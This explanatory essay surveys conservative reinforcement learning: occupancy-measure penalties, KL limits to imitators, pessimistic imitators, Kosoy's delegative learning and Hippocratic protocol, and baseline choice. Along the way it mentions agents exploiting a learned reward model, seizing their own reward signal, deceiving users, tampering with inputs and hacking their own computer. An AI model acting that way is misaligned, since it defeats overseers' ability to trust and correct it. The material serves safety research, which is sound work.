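Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model. In practice, the method cannot calculate the chi-squared distance exactly, so it estimates it with a second neural network, which learns to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the baseline's. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

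| | Baseline | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy alone always performed worse than the baseline. The KL penalty, which is standard in language-model training, compares only the action probabilities in each state. In the insulin test, the proxy rewards saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has action probabilities similar to the baseline's but lets patients' glucose go far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. In this framework,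 a language model that writes a single reply makes only one decision, so the two kinds of comparison are equivalent.

These results show that the method can work, but they do not test the guarantee. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a user who cannot measure the true reward could not identify. The medians also hide bad runs. With a KL penalty on the states visited, the median in the traffic test was −1.34 but the standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have been far worse than the baseline. For the language model, the "true" reward was itself a larger learned reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit it.

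### When the baseline is only an imitation

Developers of language models usually penalise divergence from a base model that learned to predict human text. The base model imitates human behaviour, which is the policy the developers trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the base model and still diverge from human behaviour.

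Suppose building operators never switch off the smoke extraction, but an imitator trained on limited records gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that takes it once in 1,000 times has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the operators. Even an agent that always takes it is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

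One might expect better training data to solve this. The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows why it may not. They study an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives more prior weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that fits the human records, and add an instruction to start pursuing near-maximal proxy reward once some event E happens.
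2. The addition takes Δ bits, which describe the event, the proxy reward, the search for a good policy, and a number that sets how much reward to aim for.
3. If E has never happened, the original and altered programs have made identical predictions, so the records cannot rule the altered ones out. Together they keep at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief.
4. Once E happens, the agent can behave as the altered programs would. Its divergence from the imitator is then at most Δ bits in total, however long it goes on.

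The amount of human data does not appear in this limit. More data only use up the simplest untried events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem alone does not show that the agent will do harm, because that also depends on their assumption that near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could obtain it by taking control of its own reward signal.

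Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse. A total variation of 0.02 was enough for the cooling plant's owner because a daily score cannot fall below zero. If losses are unbounded, a 2% chance of disaster may be unacceptable, and a limit of 0.02 permits it even when the imitation is perfect. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action the imitation would never take.

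### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher, and the unmodified base model played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The agent's design capped its total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

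With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence, and continuing it used little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into each episode. With 10 nats, it was only partly able to enforce the silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

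A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always behave in a way that the base model would in only about one of every 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering friendly remarks with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably differed from real teachers more than its budget implied. When episodes were longer but the total budget was the same, silence was at least as common, even though the divergence per token was lower. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving normally.

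The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can amplify a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigns low probability, but not that near-optimal policies are generally simple. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator either, and there were only seven runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little.

### An imitator that asks for help

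Cohen and colleagues also describe an imitator that avoids the problem in theory. It keeps every model of the human demonstrator that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible models assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to lowering the setpoint, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to holding it. The imitator lowers it with probability 0.1, holds it with probability 0.5, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.4.

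If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. If the rule for discarding models is cautious enough, both bounds hold throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

The imitator needs continuing supervision. The cubes of its probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare, but they may never stop. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator, or a reliable approximation to it, for a large language model.

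The results in this area differ mainly in what the agent stays close to:

| Method | What the agent stays close to | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The baseline's own actions | The baseline rarely causes the harm |
| Correlated-proxy bound | The baseline's own states and actions | The correlation is known and takes account of rare disasters |
| KL limit to an ordinary imitator | A learned copy of trusted people | The copy almost rules out what those people would never do |
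| KL limit to a pessimistic imitator | A lower limit on trusted people's probabilities | The people are among the models considered, and help is available |

The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues can show that a new agent does no worse than a base model, but not that it does no worse than the people the base model imitates. Quantilizers have the same limitation. In the smoke-extraction example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could switch off the extraction 10% of the time, although the operators never do.

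### Letting an adviser explore

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher who has worked with MIRI, also relies on human help, but uses it to avoid traps, which are irreversible actions. An agent that learns by trying everything will eventually take one. CUCRL2, the conservative learner for sequential problems, rules out traps by assuming that the agent can recover from any state.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser who can take the same actions. The adviser must never make a mistake that permanently lowers the achievable reward, and must have some minimum probability of choosing a nearly optimal action. The agent learns from what the adviser does and delegates less as it becomes more certain. Without any resets, its regret over n steps grows no faster than n^(3/4), so halving the bound on average regret per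 step takes 16 times as many steps.

Delegation can be rare. Suppose there are five possible environments, the adviser has at least a 10% chance of choosing a nearly optimal action, and the agent plans over about 100 million steps, or three years at one decision a second. The formula in the proof then gives about 4,200 expected delegations, excluding a failure case with a probability below 10%.

The proof assumes that every state is reachable from the start, but it allows states from which the agent cannot return. A commenter's objection that the result seems to apply only if the agent can always get back to every state therefore appears to be mistaken. In the published version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) likewise claims a regret bound for environments with traps, though only for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

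The assumption about the adviser is harder to defend. Kosoy calls it unrealistic for humans and notes that the method is unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes, because the adviser must already be able to avoid them all.

### Doing no worse than the user alone

In 2021, Kosoy proposed a requirement that allows for fallible users. The Hippocratic condition is that, by the user's own beliefs, the AI should not be expected to make things worse than the user would by working alone. In a simplified form, it requires

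average over possible worlds of max(0, value if the user works alone − value with the AI) ≤ ε,

whenever someone might measure the outcome. The average uses the AI's prior probabilities for the worlds, and the values are the user's.

Gains in one world cannot offset losses in another. Suppose two worlds are equally likely and the user alone would achieve 0.5 in both. An AI that achieves 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other does better by 0.15 on average. But its average shortfall is 0.05, so it fails the condition if ε is 0.02. The condition is milder than the worst-case objective of Petrik and colleagues, because a large loss in a very improbable world adds little to the average shortfall.

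An AI that always leaves decisions to the user meets the condition but is useless. Kosoy therefore sketched a protocol that could do better:

1. The user regularly reports the probability of succeeding or failing at the task in each future period, assuming no further help.
2. The AI learns to predict the user's behaviour and these reports.
3. For a short period, such as an hour, it quantilizes over what the user might do, preferring plans that should lead to a higher reported chance of success at the end.
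4. It then repeats the process from the new situation.

The AI could find a plan that raises the report by deceiving the user or tampering with the input. Kosoy counts such corruption as failure, so a well-calibrated user's estimate of the chance of failing soon already includes it. If the user estimates a 0.01% chance of failure in the next hour and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's chance of corruption is at most 0.1%. If the expected report without corruption rises from 30% to 31%, the true chance of success is at least 0.999 × 31%, or about 30.97%.

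The short period is essential. If a user expects a 70% chance of eventual failure, the limit over the whole task is 0.7/0.1 = 7, and a limit above 1 is useless. The same user may be confident that nothing will go badly wrong in the next hour.

Critics asked whether repeating the process brings back the factor of (1/q)ᵀ. Kosoy replied that each hour the AI aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that hour, rather than pursuing a long-term goal of its own in small steps. If the chance of failure in the next hour stays below 0.01% from every new starting point, the risks add instead of multiplying, and 24 rounds carry a corruption risk of at most 0.24%. But this requires the user's reports to remain accurate in situations the user might never have reached alone.

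Other objections concern usefulness. A chess program that chose only among moves its user might plausibly make would beat the user but lose to an unrestricted program. Kosoy accepts this limit on performance in exchange for safety. Another critic argues that an AI able to predict the consequences of new ideas better than its user may need to pursue goals while it thinks, and that nobody has proved regret bounds for such systems. The protocol also covers only the AI's intended outputs, so it doesn't protect against an AI that affects the world by other means, such as hacking its own computer. Kosoy later wrote that the first version was not entirely right and posted a revision. The protocol is therefore some evidence that the condition might be achievable, but weaker evidence that any existing system achieves it.

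### Baselines for tasks that nobody has done

The owner of a cooling plant can use the old controller as the baseline. For an AI agent that will design a new kind of vaccine or run a new kind of company, there is no old policy and no logs. The agent's designer has to choose a baseline, and the guarantee may depend more on that choice than on the proof.

Suppose a user working alone on a research project would have a 2% chance of success and a 0.01% chance of causing a serious accident. An AI agent would succeed half the time and cause an accident 1% of the time. If success is worth 1 and an accident −10, the user's expected score is 0.019 and the agent's is 0.4, so the agent passes on the combined score. If the designer requires it to be no worse on each objective separately, as Satija and colleagues do, the agent fails, because accidents become 100 times as likely. The user might also never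 have started the project without the agent, and compared with not trying, even the user's 0.01% chance of an accident is an increase in risk.

Doing nothing is a clear baseline before a project begins, but it can be dangerous halfway through an operation or a flight. The agent's previous version is an easy baseline to run and test, but small losses can build up over successive versions.

A human baseline also limits how much the agent can achieve. Suppose people would produce a working plan for a new task once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that succeeded half the time would have to make that plan 500 million times as likely. The 1/q bound would then give no protection against harms that people cause more often than once in 500 million attempts.

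Designers could instead divide the new task into familiar steps, such as reading papers, ordering materials and running standard tests, and compare the agent with people on each one. This provides data for every step. But ordinary steps can still combine to cause a harm that no one has seen before, and comparing the steps separately would not reveal it.
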